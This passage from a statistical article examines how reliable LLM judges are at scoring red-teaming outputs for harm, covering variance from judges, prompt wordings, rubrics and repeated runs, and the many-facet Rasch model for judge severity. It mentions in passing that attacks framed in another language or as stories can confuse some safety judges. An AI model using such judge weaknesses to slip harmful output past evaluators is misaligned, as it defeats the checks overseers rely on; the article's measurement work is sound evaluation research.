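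|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 wording | 1 | .59 | .50 | .122 |
| 1 judge, 4 wordings | 4 | .71 | .62 | .106 |
| 4 judges, 1 shared wording | 4 | .81 | .75 | .072 |
| 4 judges, each with its own wording | 4 | .85 | .80 | .061 |
| 4 judges, each with the same 4 wordings | 16 | .90 | .85 | .056 |

Collecting four scores per response raises phi much more when the scores come from four judges than when they come from four wordings, because the variance components that involve judges are larger. Giving each judge its own paraphrase of the same definition requires no extra calls and raises phi from .75 to .80. Nesting wordings within judges in this way prevents some variance components from being estimated separately in the initial study, but it helps here because it samples four wordings instead of one. Quadrupling the calls after that raises phi by only another .05.

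The relative coefficient for four judges with a shared wording is .81. The Spearman–Brown formula, the classical shortcut for such projections, overestimates it at .85 because it divides all error variance by the number of judges, although adding judges does not reduce the error from a wording they share. Brennan shows the same overestimate for essays, where doubling the number of prompts raises reliability from .74 to .82 rather than the predicted .85.

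### Why more responses do not fix the mean

Red-teaming studies usually report an average over many responses, and it is tempting to think that judge effects wash out in a large sample. They don't, if the same judge scored every response. With n_r responses, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²(X̄) = [σ²(r) + σ²(rj)/n_j + σ²(rw)/n_w + σ²(rjw)/(n_j n_w)] / n_r + σ²(j)/n_j + σ²(w)/n_w + σ²(jw)/(n_j n_w)

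The last three terms don't contain n_r. With one judge and one wording, they add up to .010 + .002 + .003 = .015, and the square root of .015 is .122. The standard error is .126 with 100 responses, .123 with 1,000, and never less than .122.

An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the error that comes from the choice of judge and wording, and data from a single judge cannot reveal it. A researcher with 10,000 responses, one judge and one wording would see a variance of about .085 among the scores, compute a standard error of .003, and report the mean to within .006 either way. As an estimate of the mean over all acceptable judges and wordings, the reported mean is accurate only to within about .24.

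*CyclicJudge* (2026) measured how much judges contribute to score variance on MT-Bench, a set of general questions for chatbots. Under the default design, constant offsets between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score.

A researcher can remove the floor on error by treating the judge and the prompt wording as fixed. The result is then the mean harm score for that judge and prompt, which is legitimate but narrower than most safety claims need. Fixing every facet would make the error zero by definition, which Brennan calls nonsensical because no measurement is that precise.

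### Responses, targets and attacks

So far the object of measurement has been the response, which suits a filter that blocks individual outputs. Red teamers more often want to know which target is safer or which attack is stronger. The theory allows any facet to become the object of measurement, a principle called symmetry, but the researcher must then work out again which variance components count as error.

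If the object is the target, the requests become a facet. Differences between a target's answers to different requests were the signal before and now count partly as noise. Severity matters less, because a judge that scores every target .1 too low leaves the differences between them unchanged. The damage comes from the target × judge interaction, as when a judge mistakes one model's style of refusal for harm. For targets t, requests i and judges j, with one wording held fixed, the relative error is

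σ²(δ) = σ²(ti)/n_i + σ²(tj)/n_j + σ²(tij)/(n_i n_j)

The middle term doesn't contain the number of requests. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, draws the consequence for benchmarks scored by language models. With a single judge, the coefficient cannot exceed

σ²(t) / [σ²(t) + σ²(tj)]

however many requests the benchmark has. In this invented example, the components are .006 for targets, .002 for target × judge, .030 for target × request and .040 for the residual. The last column is Anand's minimum detectable difference, 1.96 √(2σ²(δ)), which is how far apart two targets' mean scores must be to stand out from measurement error.

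| Requests | Judges | Relative coefficient | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | .69 | .144 |
| 1,000 | 1 | .74 | .126 |
| Unlimited | 1 | .75 | .124 |
| 100 | 2 | .80 | .107 |

Two judges with 100 requests do better than one judge with any number.

Anand measured the ceiling on single-judge reliability on real benchmarks. Nine judges scored each answer from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench the ceiling was .600, well below the conventional standard of .8, and reaching .8 with 30 questions would have taken 25 judges. But the panel included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge run through a different provider. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to .798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. On the other three question sets, one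 current judge could reach .8. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the researcher says which judges it generalizes to.

Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers also raised the ceiling from .623 to .798 on matched material, and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was .986, though with only 11 systems. These comparisons had a position bias: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. They are also of limited use for an ASR, because they don't establish whether either response counts as harmful.

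The same formulas apply to harm scores, but the numbers may differ because these benchmarks measure the general quality of answers. The numbers also depend on how different the systems are. When the comparison was limited to ten leading models, system differences on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% of the variance to 2.8%, so a panel that can separate a weak target from a strong one may fail to separate two strong ones. Treating the 14 models as the objects of measurement, instead of the 42 configurations, lowered the nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench from .600 to .404.

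Estimating a coefficient for targets also requires a reasonable number of targets. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had five and obtained a coefficient of .251, with a 95% interval from 0 to .879, which covers most of the possible range. The minimum detectable difference is more useful with so few targets, because its formula does not include the variance between targets.

When the object of measurement is the attack, the attack × judge interaction is the main concern. An attack that makes targets answer in another language or inside a story may confuse some judges and not others, as in Nguyen and colleagues' results. Targets become a facet in this design, which is random if the claim is that an attack works on models in general and fixed if a company is testing only its own models.

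### Why rubrics with different criteria are fixed

Researchers can add rubrics as another random facet and average over them when the rubrics are paraphrases of one definition, like the 12 prompts that Zhang compared. Such rubrics are interchangeable, and their average estimates something the researcher wants to know.

Rubrics with different criteria fail the exchangeability test, because someone who wants to know whether a response could cause harm would not accept a compliance score instead. If they were pooled anyway, the universe score would be an average over "all rubrics", and nobody can say which rubrics belong in that set or in what proportion. In the earlier invented example of a compliance judge and a harm judge, averaging over the two gives targets X and Y the same success rate, 35%, which hides that the judges ranked the targets in opposite orders. Adding more rubrics would only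 move the average toward whichever criterion was more common in the sample.

Shavelson warns against averaging over the conditions of a fixed facet, the usual treatment, when those conditions differ in kind. Averaging a teacher's performance in mathematics and English, for example, loses information about both. The researcher should instead start by analysing the facet as if it were random. If the variance components for the facet and its interaction with the object of measurement are large, the researcher then analyses each condition separately. For harm scores, that means estimating one set of variance components and one success rate per criterion.

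Random rubrics are useful as a diagnostic. If several definitions of harm rank the targets in the same order, a reader who rejects one of them can still accept the result. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, similarly treats agreement between testing methods as evidence of validity. But Brennan adds that if scores change with the rubric, nobody can interpret them without knowing the rubric.

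Fixing a facet also raises the coefficients, so researchers should say when they have done it. In the response example, fixing wording moves the response × wording component from error to signal and raises the relative coefficient for one judge from .59 to .64. The coefficient rises because the claim now covers only the wordings used, not because the judge is better. Researchers also fix wording, without reporting it, when they correlate two judges that used a single prompt. Brennan found that hidden fixed conditions like this make agreement between human raters look better than it is.

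### Yes-or-no verdicts

Analysis of variance assumes continuous scores, but many harm judges return only yes or no. Shavelson cites work by L. Muthén on right-or-wrong test items, where analysis of variance overestimated the error components and underestimated reliability. Components estimated on a weaker target also won't describe a safer one, because the variance of a yes-or-no verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the share of yeses. That variance is .25 for a target with an ASR of 50% and .0475 for one with an ASR of 5%.

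The simplest remedy is to analyse the graded score, where one exists, and apply the cutoff afterwards. If the data are yes-or-no from the start, researchers can fit a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the same sources of variation on a scale such as the logit. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes this way of fitting generalizability models. The many-facet Rasch model also uses logits. Components on a logit scale don't translate directly into percentage points of ASR, however, so analysing the yes-or-no verdicts directly is still a reasonable first look at how much a reported rate depends on the judge.

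### Few judges, and judges that share mistakes

Cronbach and colleagues warned that variance components are unstable when a study has only a couple of observers. With four judges, the judge component has three degrees of freedom. If judges' averages are normally distributed and other error in them is negligible, a 95% interval around an estimate of .010 runs from roughly .003 to .14. That uncertainty would carry over to the projections in the tables above. Adding responses would not narrow this interval, so the researcher needs to add judges, or at least report an interval around each component.

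Judges' errors may also be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, mainly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It converts the average correlation between judges' errors, φ̄, into an effective number of judges, k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄], where k is the actual number. For nine judges, an average correlation of about .44 gives an effective number of two.

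This result and Anand's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. When Anand merged judges into groups of two or three, the system × judge component shrank almost exactly as the theory predicts. Averaging reduces disagreement among judges at the predicted rate, but not the errors they share. If every judge flags parodies as harmful, parodies have high universe scores, and the analysis counts the shared error as real variation in harm.

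In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of human experts, and combining the models produced ratings that predicted how much pupils learned less well. In a separate check on summaries, Anand raised the relative coefficient from .711 to .959 by adding judges and articles, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from .596 to .710.

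Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. In Anand's data, open models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family, while the same model served through a second provider added almost no disagreement. Still, no panel can detect an error that all its members make, so at least a sample of the responses needs human labels.

### Repeats that never change

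At temperature 0, a setting that makes a language model pick its most likely output, a judge tends to return the same verdict every time, which can be mistaken for perfect reliability. Caching can lead to the same mistake. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, so run-to-run variation appeared to be zero.

Repeats hold the judge and the wording constant, so they measure only the randomness of the judge's output and can't reveal the effects of either. A deterministic judge gives the same score on every repeat, so researchers have to vary its instructions to learn anything from it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that gave the same score every time under a given wording but was sensitive to the wording itself. Repeating the judgment would have given a coefficient of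 1. Crossing 210 responses with three wordings gave a phi of .865 and recovered the wording component on average, but three wordings were too few to estimate that component precisely. Its estimates averaged .177, with a standard deviation of .183 across simulated studies.

For every budget that Anand examined, the best plan was to run each judge once and spend the rest on more judges and questions.

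### Coefficients that describe the responses instead of the judge

Zhu shows that three reliability statistics provide little information about the judge. These statistics are attractive to teams short on time because they need only one judge, one prompt and no human labels. Zhu tested them on 210 artificial science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims, so the correct verdict on every claim was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, and the analysis covers the 180 answers for which its output was usable.

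The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20) measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was .522 for the judge's verdicts and .523 for the correct verdicts. KR-20 therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

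Φ(λ), a version of phi for a pass mark λ, is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, although it looks like the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. The judge's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time, while Φ(λ) was between .52 and .74. Even for error-free verdicts, Φ(λ) was .54 to .68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, another common statistic, was .75 to .85 for the same error-free verdicts because it includes the choice of checklist items as a source of error.

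Zhu tested one judge on one artificial dataset, but the main argument follows from the design. If a single judge and prompt produced all the data, researchers cannot attribute any variance component to the judge. They could easily make that mistake with harm rubrics that check for a list of dangerous details.

Adding judges to the design gives them their own variance component, but any coefficient still depends on how much the responses vary. Suppose the judges in the worked example score a well-defended target whose responses are nearly all harmless, so that the response component drops from .050 to .010 while the other components stay the same. With one judge and one wording, the relative coefficient falls from .59 to .22 and phi from .50 to .17, although the judges are as severe and as erratic as before. The error variances don't change, so a study should report them and the components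 alongside any coefficient.

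## Measured variance from judges, prompts, rubrics and repeated runs

No published study appears to have crossed judges, prompt wordings and rubrics on one set of red-teaming responses and estimated every variance component. Zhang lists a crossed design with several judges as future work. One study estimates the variance from both judges and prompt wordings on a general safety benchmark, and several others measure only one source of variance on jailbreak or agent-safety data. The rest concern essays, school lessons and chatbot answers, so their estimates may not apply to judgments of harm.

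### Judges on a safety benchmark

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* comes closest to a full study of these sources of variance. Its data concern harm, though not jailbreaks. Four models answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, and produced 141 usable responses. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions, with eight repeats. The quantity measured is the benchmark's mean score.

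| Source | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Response, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |
| Repeated runs | under 0.5% |
| Each remaining source | under 5% |

A component's share of the variance can be very different for a mean than for a single score. In the invented example used earlier to explain generalizability theory, severity made up 10% of the variance of a single score. It makes up 65% (.010/.0154) of the variance of the mean of 200 responses under one judge and one wording, because averaging over responses doesn't reduce it. Messing's 43.8% should be compared with the 65%, not the 10%. *CyclicJudge* found the same contrast on MT-Bench, where differences between questions were the largest source of variance in single scores but offsets between judges dominated the benchmark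 score.

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. When Messing dropped one judge at a time, the total stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge produced the result. But pairs drawn from the same three judges provide little evidence of how a fourth would behave.

About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most of the variance came from a small share of borderline cases in which judges differed over whether a refusal was adequate. The difference could equally be one of criterion or severity, and the variance decomposition can't separate the two. It also has no target × judge term, so it shows how uncertain the average safety score is but not whether the judges would rank the four models differently.

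Ordinary standard errors, which ignore the choice of judge and wording, were 53% to 70% too small in this analysis and a companion one on political text, so correct confidence intervals would be two to three times as wide.

### Human and model raters of essays

Human raters also differ in severity, so it is useful to know whether language models differ more. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained human raters with seven language models on 120 essays in Chinese by 30 students. Each student wrote two stories and two email replies, and the object of measurement was the student's writing ability. These are some of the variance components for overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 6.

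| Component | Stories, human | Stories, models | Emails, human | Emails, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .286 | .345 | .504 | .345 |
| Rater | .091 | .036 | .096 | .000 |
| Rater × task | .000 | .070 | .004 | .188 |
| Student × rater | .059 | .094 | .054 | .021 |
| Residual | .068 | .311 | .088 | .396 |

On any particular task, the models differed in severity more than the humans did. Those differences include both the rater and the rater × task components, which sum to .106 for models and .091 for humans on stories, and to .188 and .100 on emails. The models look more uniform than the humans in the rater row alone because their differences in severity changed from task to task and partly cancelled in the average. The same could happen across harm categories in red teaming, where a judge that is severe on fraud and lenient on self-harm could look average overall.

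The residual was more than four times as large for models as for humans. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the relative coefficient was .81 for humans and .71 for models.

Two human raters give only one degree of freedom for the human rater component, and four of the seven models were versions of ChatGPT, some now very old. The rater component for models may not usually be this small, since it was 16.7% of total variance in Sunkavalli's larger essay study.

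### Prompt wording

The wording of the judge prompt alone contributed almost nothing to the variance on AILuminate, but it changed one target's harmful rate by 24 points in Zhang's experiment. Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six targets' answers to 400 HarmBench requests under each of 12 prompts.

Zhang reports ranges, not variance components, but the components can be estimated from the published rates. The results below come from an analysis of variance on the 72 rates, one for each combination of target and prompt. The target is the object of measurement, and the unit is percentage points of harmful responses.

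| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 77.1 | 72% |
| Wording | 16.2 | 15% |
| Target × wording, with residual | 13.3 | 12% |

A typical prompt shifts the average harmful rate by about 4 points, the square root of 16.2. With a single prompt, the relative coefficient for ranking targets is .85 (77.1/90.4), and phi is .72. These estimates treat the 12 prompts as independent draws, although Zhang wrote them as three versions of each of four designs.

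One reason for the disagreement with AILuminate is that Zhang used a single judge, so the wording component also includes the wording × judge interaction, which was 12.4% in Messing's analysis. Wordings that made one judge flag more responses evidently did not have the same effect on the others, so the effect mostly disappeared when averaged over judges, which a team with one judge cannot do.

Another reason is the mix of requests. Copyright requests made up a quarter of Zhang's set, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not vary at all. The copyright variation alone can move the overall rate by almost 10 points, while the rate averaged over the six targets had a total range of about 12. Most of the wording effect therefore seems to come from copyright requests, where Zhang notes that people may reasonably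 disagree about whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful.

Wording also had a systematic effect. Zhang's third version of each design gave average harmful rates of 15.8% to 17.6%, while the other eight prompts gave 5.7% to 14.5%. The prompts differed in details such as whether they called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". Zhang suspects that such phrases affect how strict the judge is but did not test them separately.

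The share of variance due to prompt wording also depends on which prompts a researcher includes. Messing shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge. With four prompts, the share was 2.7%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they reached one. If Messing had kept that prompt and scored those answers as wrong, the share would have been 70%.

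In their study of mathematics lessons, Hardy and Kim standardized each rating, subtracted a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and analyzed variation in the squared difference rather than in the ratings themselves. The choice of model accounted for a median of 7% of the variation in this error. The choice of prompt accounted for a median of 2%, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%, so the data hardly constrain the effect of wording. Standardization may also have removed some differences in severity before the analysis.

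Interactions with particular lessons accounted for larger shares of the variance. The combination of model, rating item and transcript accounted for 19%, and model, prompt and transcript for 14%. If harm judges behave the same way, a prompt change that improves ratings on one set of attacks may worsen them on another.

### Rubrics

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured the effects of rewording a rubric without changing its standard and of rewording it to change the standard deliberately. Four small LLM judges compared records of AI agents carrying out tasks with a written policy and judged each record safe or unsafe.

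To test rewording, the researchers restructured the policy's sentences, substituted synonyms, or moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front. Three annotators checked that each rewrite kept the meaning. Verdicts can change even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also reran the original prompt and subtracted that rate of change. After this correction, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four judges.

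Weng and colleagues then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". This flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. They conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength, but in their figures the meaningful change had at least three times the effect.

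The sample probably exaggerates both effects, because the human labels depended on the strictness of the standard for half the records drawn from the main benchmark, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark. Still, 18% to 43% of the flips under equivalent rewrites occurred on clear cases. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no more flips under equivalent rewrites than under reruns.

These are flip rates, so they don't convert into variance components, but they support treating a policy's strictness as fixed and its wording as random.

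Even under a single rubric, a judge's verdict may not follow from the criteria it was told to apply. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot questions, most of them unrelated to harm. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. A regression on the five criterion scores left, on average, about 55% of the variance in verdicts unexplained.

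The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, rising to about 90% when that model judged without writing out its reasoning. Correlations between most of the criteria were above .93, so a judge's safety score added little information beyond its style score.

Feuer and colleagues used only one rubric, so they could not estimate the share of variance due to the rubric, and the 55% is not that share. The unexplained variance mixes random variation with any considerations outside the rubric. It may also include legitimate judgment, because judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion mattered for each question, whereas the regression kept each criterion's weight the same across questions.

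Red teamers can avoid this gap by calculating the verdict from the component scores, as FAR.AI does with its three cutoffs. The verdict then always follows the rubric, but the component scores may still measure the same thing.

### Repeated runs

The most detailed figures on repeated runs come from ordinary chatbot tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored the same answers to 29 questions 50 times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation, here the share of score variance due to stable differences between answers, was .58 for GPT-4o-mini and .77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 55.3% of the variance was between questions, and Yagubyan treats the 44.7% within questions as noise.

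That noise share is high partly because the answers were so similar. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The variance within questions was .359, a standard deviation of .6 points. Together with the noise share, this implies a variance between questions of about .444. If the answers had been twice as spread out in quality, the variance between questions would have been four times as large and the noise share would have dropped to 17%, with no change in the judge.

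When the judges instead picked the better of two answers, on average 13.6% of the runs on a question differed from the majority verdict. Changing the judge or the prompt had a larger effect. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of 29 questions, and rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. These differences remained after 20 to 50 runs, so more repeats would not have removed them.

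Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied randomness in red teaming by running four attacks against five open models, with two sizes of the classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. They counted an attack run as successful only if the judge flagged it on all of k calls, and defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of successful runs. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. With the judge at temperature 0, ten calls gave the same ASR as one, so the researchers attribute the whole decline to randomness in the judge.

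A single random verdict gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would flag a response, so their conclusion that a single call inflates the ASR doesn't follow. A response that the judge flags 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being flagged in all ten calls. Requiring unanimity therefore raises the severity of the scoring procedure, much as a higher cutoff would. For the same reason, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR under this rule by 15 to 54 points.

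Changing the random seed for the attacks also moved the attack success rate (ASR), by at most 20 percentage points in most combinations but by 50 in one. Monteuuis and colleagues used only ten requests in that test, so a single changed outcome moved the ASR by ten points. The ranges from this small sample don't establish the relative size of the two sources of variation.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separated the sources more cleanly. They ran the same attack three times on 100 requests against one undefended model, and recorded which requests succeeded each time. The correlation between two runs' yes-or-no outcomes averaged .62. To isolate the judge, they scored one full set of responses twice, taking the majority of several calls each time. Those two sets of verdicts correlated at .93. (The paper calls this correlation φ, but it is not the phi of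 generalizability theory.)

The attack thus contributed much more inconsistency than the judge. Correcting the .62 for the judge's own reproducibility of .93 raises it only to .62/.93, or about .67. The majority votes make the judge look somewhat more consistent than its single calls, which, on identical prompts, disagreed about success in 4.7% of pairs and gave different rubric scores in 17.6%. These disagreements occurred at temperature 0, where Llama Guard had been perfectly stable, so a zero temperature does not guarantee a repeatable judge.

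The request was the largest measured source of variance in Alotaibi and Ahmed's data. They fitted a logistic model to the outcomes across all defences and runs, with a separate difficulty for each request. The standard deviation of difficulty was 2.73 logits. Since a logistic model fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or 3.29, requests accounted for 2.73²/(2.73² + 3.29), or 69%, of the variance on that scale once the defence was held constant. This is a share of the variance in single outcomes, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that judges dominate the variance in the AILuminate mean.

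### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

Repeated runs of the same judge can't reveal its severity. A mistake that the judge makes in every run raises the correlation between runs, because the response × judge variance component counts as signal when the judge is fixed.

Norman and colleagues found two judges that were repeatable but biased on general questions unrelated to harm, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their rates of choosing the answer in the first position were 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Flash, was off by 0.2 points.

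Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge had the same weakness on jailbreak data. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and counted 494 successes, while the judge counted 402. Measured against the human labels, the judge's precision was .85 and its recall was .69, so it missed almost a third of the successes. The sample deliberately included many of the responses that were hardest for the judge to classify, so these error rates are worse than they would be on the full data. Relying on one annotator also makes the human labels less reliable as a reference, although that annotator gave the same label 93% of the time when shown some responses again.

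The judge also refused to rate 240 of the 8,003 responses it received. A second judge, from another developer, counted 167 of those 240 as successful attacks. Treating every refusal to judge as a failed attack, as an automated pipeline easily could, would have understated the ASR by 7 to 9 percentage points for nearly every defence tested.

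## The many-facet Rasch model applied to harm judges

The many-facet Rasch model estimates the severity of each judge and the harm level of each response on one scale, whereas generalizability theory estimates how much judges vary as a group. Georg Rasch designed the original model for tests with two facets, examinees and questions, and Linacre's extension adds others, such as raters. In Rasch models, the things being measured also count as a facet.

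### From yes or no to a rating scale

The model works with odds instead of probabilities. If a judge has a 75% chance of flagging a response, the odds are 3 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the logit, is 1.10. Even odds give a logit of 0. For yes-or-no verdicts, the model is

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ_n − α_j

where P is the chance that judge j flags response n, θ_n is the response's harm level and α_j is the judge's severity. A judge has an even chance of flagging a response whose harm level equals the judge's severity. In this invented example, two judges score three responses.

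| Chance of a flag | Harm level −2 | Harm level 0 | Harm level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with severity −1 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 65% |
| Judge with severity +1 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 35% |

Severity matters most for borderline responses. The judges are always 2 logits apart, but the gap between them is 46 percentage points for the middle response and 22 for the other two.

For graded scores and rubrics with several items, the model becomes

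ln[P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side compares the chance that judge j gives response n category k on item i with the chance of the category just below. The item difficulty δ_i is higher for items on which high harm scores are harder to reach. For example, "gives exact quantities" would have a higher δ_i than "addresses the request". If the judge gives only one overall score, this term drops out. The threshold τ_k is the point at which category k becomes as likely as the one below it when item difficulty and judge severity are both zero. Sachdeva and Boudol use the same equation for hateful text.

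Suppose two judges sort responses into no, partial and full compliance, with thresholds at −1 and 1. For a response at harm level 0, the first judge, with severity −1, has step logits of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The three categories have relative weights of 1, e² and e², which give probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%. For the second judge, with severity +1, the probabilities are 47%, 47% and 6%. If only full compliance counts as success, the first judge would record a success 47% of the time and the second 6%.

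### Recovering severity from the verdicts

In practice, researchers see only the verdicts, not the harm levels, but they can estimate the difference in severity from the judges' disagreements. Suppose the two judges score 300 responses, 100 at each of the three harm levels. The model predicts that the first judge alone will flag about 105 responses and the second alone about 14. The natural logarithm of 105/14 is 2.01, close to the true difference of 2.

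This works because the harm level cancels. For any response, the chance that only the first judge flags it, divided by the chance that only the second does, is

e^(θ_n − α₁) / e^(θ_n − α₂) = e^(α₂ − α₁)

The standard error is √(1/105 + 1/14), or .28, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.6. The two average flag rates, 65% and 35%, differ by only 1.25 logits, because averaging over responses with different harm levels shrinks the gap.

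Responses on which all the judges agree add nothing to this estimate of relative severity, so only the 112 disputed responses in Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges contributed to it. When two judges' disagreements all go in the same direction, as the 14 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did in Wang and colleagues' test, the data give a lower limit on the difference in severity but no upper limit. If those two judges applied the same criterion, GPT-5.2 was more severe by at least 1.2 logits (exact 95% interval).

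### The zero point and the estimates

Adding 5 to every harm level and every severity would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only differences. Programs fix the origin by convention, usually setting the average of every facet but one to zero. *Facets requires specifications and data*, a Winsteps manual page for Linacre's program Facets, gives an example that leaves the examinee facet free. If a harm analysis leaves responses free, zero is the average severity of the judges in the panel. A severity of +1 then means one logit above that average, and replacing a few judges shifts every judge's value. The sign in published tables is also worth checking, because the same example codes raters by leniency, so a high value means a generous rater.

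The usual estimation method is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed scores most probable. In the joint version, the program starts with guessed values and compares each judge's total score with the predicted total. It raises the severity of judges who flagged less than predicted, adjusts the estimates for the responses in the same way, and repeats until the totals match. This method exaggerates differences when only a few judges score each response. With two judges it doubles them, so the example above would give 4 logits instead of 2.

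Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the exaggeration by treating harm levels as draws from a distribution, often a normal one. A normal distribution poorly describes a red-teaming set with hundreds of refusals and a few dozen successes. The free R package mfrmr, described in CRAN's *Estimation and Diagnostics for Many-Facet Measurement Models* (2026), offers both methods, so researchers can check whether the choice changes their results.

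### Fit, separation and thresholds

After fitting the model, researchers compare each score a judge gave with the score the model predicts. Dividing the difference by its expected standard deviation gives a standardized residual. A judge's outfit is the average of its squared standardized residuals. Infit is a weighted version of this average in which borderline responses count most. Both should be near 1, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* gives .5 to 1.5 as the conventional range.

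Suppose the judge with severity +1 scores ten responses at each of the three harm levels and flags one at −2. Under the model, that flag had a 5% chance, so its squared standardized residual is about 20. It adds .67 to the judge's outfit but only .21 to its infit. A high outfit with a normal infit points to a few improbable verdicts, which someone should read. A high infit suggests that the judge is erratic on borderline responses or applies a different criterion.

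Values well below 1 mean that the verdicts are more regular than the Rasch model predicts, which is likely when a language model flags everything above a sharp cutoff and nothing below it. Neither statistic detects severity, because the Rasch model already accounts for it.

Separation compares the spread of the estimates with their measurement error. If judges' estimated severities have a standard deviation of 1 and a typical standard error of .3, the spread after removing error is √(1 − .09), or .95. The separation ratio is .95/.3, about 3.2, and the corresponding reliability is .91. *Analyzing rater severity in a freshman composition course* uses a separation index to indicate how many distinct levels of severity a panel contains, and an "all same" chi-square test to check whether raters differ. High separation is good for responses because it means the scores distinguish them, but high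 separation among judges means they are not interchangeable. With thousands of responses, the chi-square test will detect even trivial differences between judges, so the size of those differences in logits is more informative.

Separation reliability also depends on how many raters score each response. In *Beyond Score Alignment*, the reliability for news summaries was .859 with eight human raters and .948 with 17 language models. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 17 human raters would have reached about .93, so most of the models' advantage comes from their larger panel.

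Thresholds are disordered when a higher category has a lower threshold than the one before it. If the thresholds in the three-category example were 1 and −1 instead of −1 and 1, a response at zero, scored by a judge at zero, would have probabilities of 42%, 16% and 42%. The middle category would not be the most likely at any harm level, and the usual remedy is to merge it with a neighbour. The judge in Wan and colleagues' study that gave few scores in the middle of its 0–10 scale would probably show this pattern. Thresholds can be disordered even when agreement is good, as Sachdeva and Boudol found with ratings of hateful text. Some fitting procedures hide the problem, including the one in *Beyond Score Alignment*, which forces the thresholds into order.

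### The trap in attack loops

Suppose two teams run attack loops, each with its own judge. Loop A reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% per attempt and loop B reports 35%. The outputs could be equally harmful but scored by judges whose severity differs by 2 logits, the judges could be equally severe but loop A's attack stronger, or both severity and attack strength could differ. If each judge scores only its own loop's outputs, no amount of data can distinguish these explanations, because raising judge A's severity and the harm level of all of loop A's outputs by the same amount leaves the probability of every score unchanged.

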